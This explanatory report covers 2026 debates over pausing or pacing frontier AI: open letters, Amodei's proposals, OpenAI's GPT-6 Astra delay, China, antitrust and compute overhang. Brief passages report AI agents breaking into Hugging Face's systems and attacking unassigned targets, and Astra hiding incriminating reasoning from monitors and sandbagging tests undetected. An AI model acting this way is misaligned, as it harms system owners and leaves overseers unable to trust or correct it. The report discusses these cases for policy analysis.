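Experience supports the idea that people learn about AI models by using them. European legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act only after millions of people had tried ChatGPT. Whether mistakes stay small depends on timing. Splitting a year's progress into twelve releases instead of three makes each step smaller but leaves the total the same, so defenders who are already falling behind would not catch up.

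In a 2023 essay, Altman wrote that OpenAI would change its plans if the harms of continuous release began to outweigh the benefits, and that leading developers might one day have to agree to limit the growth of training compute. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, he said that developers might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

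### Stopping for a time

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, carries the date 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its argument has four parts:

1. AI that competes with humans at general tasks could do profound harm to society.
2. Developers can't reliably understand, predict or control the models they are building.
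3. They are in a race, so a pause has to include all the important ones, and outsiders must be able to verify it.
4. Experts could use the time to agree on safety rules for the whole industry.

The signers called on all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if they refused. No leading developer stopped. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

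The following year was still a partial test of what society would do with more time. On Epoch AI's data, no released model beat GPT-4 for 352 days, almost twice as long as the signers had asked for. Developers kept training successors, so this wasn't a pause. During that time, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI. The extra time was useful, but it didn't by itself lead the industry to adopt a common set of binding safety rules.

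Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises a related objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them could have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei was not neutral, since Anthropic was building a rival to GPT-4 at the time.

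Later calls were for a stop that lasts until certain conditions are met, rather than for a fixed period. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". The call drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Such a ban could not expire before the safety work was finished, but it might never end.

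### Pacing the frontier

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. Its case for slowing down without stopping depends on these claims:

1. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been advancing much faster, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of models.
2. Safety methods are not keeping up. The agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, and more capable agents that behaved in the same way could do catastrophic damage.
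3. Current models are advanced enough for safety researchers to learn a great deal from them, so extra time would now be useful.
4. Stopping altogether would give up great benefits or leave powerful AI to authoritarian states.

Amodei defines pacing as companies taking enough time to make their models safe and outsiders confirming that they have done so. Training and technical progress would continue. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

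Under the plan, each leading company would first give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, including to how it trains its models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would block such an agreement. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

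METR's findings support the claim that progress is speeding up, at least for Anthropic, though researchers dispute how much of the speedup comes from AI. The danger from more capable agents is harder to assess. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of them could take over the entire internet, but he gives no calculation to support that timeframe.

### Who agreed, and what they promised

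Six weeks earlier, AI company employees had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for the means to slow AI development. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports more than 1,290 signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* quotes their statement that society may need "the option to buy time". Someone could support having that option without wanting a slowdown yet.

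*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a count of signatories from the evening of 28 July. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The count used LinkedIn for staff numbers.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they committed to |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees of four companies | Nothing; they asked the US government to help develop a verifiable way to slow AI |
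| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Outside evaluators with employee-like access |
| 12 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI | The same |
| 12 September | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Nothing beyond an endorsement |
| September | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Agreement in principle |
| 30 November | Anthropic | A 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve later ones, a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, and a pause in general releases |

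*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes in full the reply in which Altman made his promise. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not want to take part in any joint limit on development, according to *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026).

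The September promises covered who could watch development but didn't specify a slower pace. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gave figures for Anthropic's own slowdown. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety researchers can use it immediately. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. No security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic is also pausing general releases until it has better software for detecting misuse.

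Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them. The company withdrew a similar promise in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control.

### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had already delayed a model, GPT-6 Astra, in August. On the 7th it announced that, after internal tests, it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework required suitable safeguards before OpenAI went further.

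OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, slowed the rest of the model's development and expanded its safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. It also told the White House about the delay, though it was not obliged to. The Hugging Face break-in had not involved Astra, but OpenAI was already tightening security. Earlier that week, one of its technical staff had told a security conference that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security.

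OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms the critical rating and describes these precautions:

- Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally.
- OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated it more strictly, and monitored everything it did internally, including its written reasoning.
- It trained Astra to resist attempts to get around its safeguards, and to be more cautious with users whom OpenAI had flagged as high-risk.
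- It extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model operates tools.

Selected organisations then got Astra a few days before paying customers did.

In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal anything incriminating there. When testers told it to do badly on a test, it could do so undetected. These results came from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that Astra does this in ordinary use. But they suggest that four weeks of extra work had not solved the problem of supervising such a model.

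Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the delay was, because the company had not announced a release date. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra was slightly shorter than usual for OpenAI's main models, so either the delay was short or Astra would otherwise have come out unusually early.

Astra is good evidence that a developer can delay a model because of the model's capabilities, without an agreement with its rivals. It is weaker evidence that a developer can do so for many months. OpenAI also wrote the framework, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough, which is why Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators.

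### Rivals in China

The most common objection is that Chinese developers would use any American slowdown to catch up. President Trump rejected pacing for this reason in September, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026).

How quickly the best open-weight models could catch up with the best closed ones depends on how much the developers of the closed models slow down. The open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail by about eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In this illustration, both groups gain 14 points a year before the slowdown.

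| Leaders' new rate (points a year) | Followers' rate (points a year) | Time until the followers catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a full stop) | 14 | 7 months |
| 7 | 14 | 14 months |
| 10 | 14 | 24 months |
| 7 | 7 | Never |

A six-month stop would use up most of the lead. A moderate slowdown would use it up gradually, but would also gain only a modest amount of time. At 10 points a year, leaders would take about 17 months to make what is now a year's progress, a gain of five months. To gain a full year over the same distance, they would have to halve their rate to 7 points a year, and followers who kept up their old pace would overtake them after 14 months. Amodei's "extra year or two" therefore probably requires China to slow down as well.

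Part of that could happen without an agreement, because Chinese developers that train on American models' outputs would have less to copy. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The third route is diplomacy. So far the two governments have set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit anyone's training.

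So the objection is strong against a long unilateral stop but weak against delays of a few weeks. At the recent rate, Anthropic's six-week delay equals about 1.6 points, a fifth of the gap.

### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification.

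According to Lawfare, a credible pause needs clear rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but those rules also make it easier to attack in court. An agreement that contains them looks very much like competitors deciding together when to bring products to market.

Four consumers filed such a case in California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. *Buist v. Anthropic* accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and seeks an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint cites no leaked documents and doesn't dispute that the safety concerns are real. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, so that the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

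Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers present this sequence as proof that the companies knew the risk and went ahead. But companies can share the opinion that AI should slow down without agreeing to slow it, and the September promises included no limit on output. Talks between the companies about a common limit would be much riskier.

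Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance from the agencies would help. A company can already ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. One expert doubted that agencies could weigh safety against competition, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Hanley and Rao call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

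Antitrust law does not prevent a slowdown as such. A company can delay its own model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and Congress can impose the same limit on everyone. The law is mainly an obstacle to Amodei's second step if companies try to carry it out by themselves.

### A jump after the pause

A pause in training would not stop companies from buying chips or thinking of better methods. When it ended, they could use all the new chips and methods at once. Altman argued for starting early in a 2023 essay for this reason, saying that progress would be more gradual if fewer unused chips had accumulated.

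If every developer stopped large training runs for six months, a company whose spending on compute triples each year could afterward spend about 1.7 times as much as before. If methods improved 2.8-fold a year, each dollar would also achieve about 1.7 times as much, so the first new run could use nearly three times as much effective compute as the last. Six months of progress at the recent rate is seven points on the capabilities index, more than the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. If all of it arrived in one release, society would get a six-month pause followed by a larger jump than usual.

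The jump would probably be smaller than that. If the pause covered experiments too, developers would have fewer improvements to store up. They might also order fewer chips if they couldn't use them. A better answer is to limit capability rather than time, so that developers reach a second limit soon after they pass the first.

Pachocki proposed limits of this kind on 22 November. They would be set on a model's loss after pretraining, and developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a particular milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute because loss also falls when a developer finds a more efficient method.

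Comparing loss between companies is difficult, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a page, so that each has a total loss of 800. The loss per token is 0.80 if one company's software splits the page into 1,000 tokens, but 0.67 if another's splits it into 1,200. The second company then appears to have crossed the limit, although its model is no better. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but the companies would also have to use the same test text.

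Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that each company measures its loss on its own private code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, possibly "a more dangerous path". OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, so a limit based only on loss would treat the two models the same. Pachocki also proposed using "other measurements", but nobody has yet agreed which ones.

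### The cost of delayed benefits

Slower progress may also delay cures, and even a year's delay could mean that some patients die of diseases that would have been curable. Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, writes about a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

One way to compare this cost with the risk is to ask how much safer a delay would have to make the world. If a catastrophe would destroy many years of AI's benefits, a delay is worthwhile when:

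Reduction in the probability of catastrophe > years of delay / years of benefits lost in a catastrophe

If a catastrophe would eliminate 50 years of benefits, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points, and a six-week delay only if it does so by more than about 0.2. This calculation treats all years alike and leaves out deaths from the catastrophe itself. Including those deaths would strengthen the case for delay. The main weakness of the calculation is that nobody has measured how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. If safety researchers made no good use of the time, the reduction could be zero.

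A delay may also do less harm than it seems. People could keep using existing models, which organisations are still learning to use well. And if regulators receive more drug candidates than they can handle, as Amodei expects, some discoveries would only have waited for review. But a delay would still harm patients whose treatment depends on a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Whether the leaders are protecting themselves

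A company that is ahead stands to gain if everyone slows down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, accused Amodei of arguing for an end to open-source AI and for concentrating power in Anthropic. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, after it announced the training delay.

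Other critics think Anthropic is doing far too little. On 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signers say Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also point out that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February. Anthropic said the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so their agreement that Anthropic was inconsistent doesn't mean they agreed on what it should do.

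The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that the voluntary 14-day wait amounts to slowing down to 85 km/h, when the driver ought to stop. Such waits would indeed add little time. If six more generations separated today's models from a dangerous level, they would add at most 84 days. According to Parekh, Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months over the same six generations. That is about as much time as Amodei hopes to gain, but the gain would be smaller because researchers would continue working with the previous model during each wait.

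An argument can be right even if the people making it have mixed motives, but those motives are a reason to prefer rules that require some sacrifice from the leaders and that outsiders can check. Anthropic's training delay does involve some sacrifice, since, as Amodei writes, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not directly burden small rivals. But a capability limit could benefit whichever company was ahead when it took effect, by stopping rivals from overtaking it.

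Outside evaluators could ease some of the suspicion. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

### Releases before and after 12 September 2026

Release dates show no slowdown so far.

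| Releases | Interval |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, five intervals | 67 days on average (28 to 98) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 56 days |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | About 70 days |
| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, with one version in between | 77 days on average |

Only the interval from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra falls almost entirely after Amodei's essay, and its length is close to OpenAI's earlier average. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon a month after the essay, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four weeks after that.

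By 5 December only 84 days had passed since the essay, and developers had probably begun most of the work on the autumn's models before it appeared. Release dates also don't always show whether a developer has paused. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

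Anthropic's pause in general releases began three weeks after Fable 5.2 came out. At the company's recent pace, its next version would not have been due until late January 2027, so the pause can't be visible in its release dates before then. OpenAI's longest interval between main models since GPT-5 is 98 days, and it would exceed that only if it released no new main model until late February.
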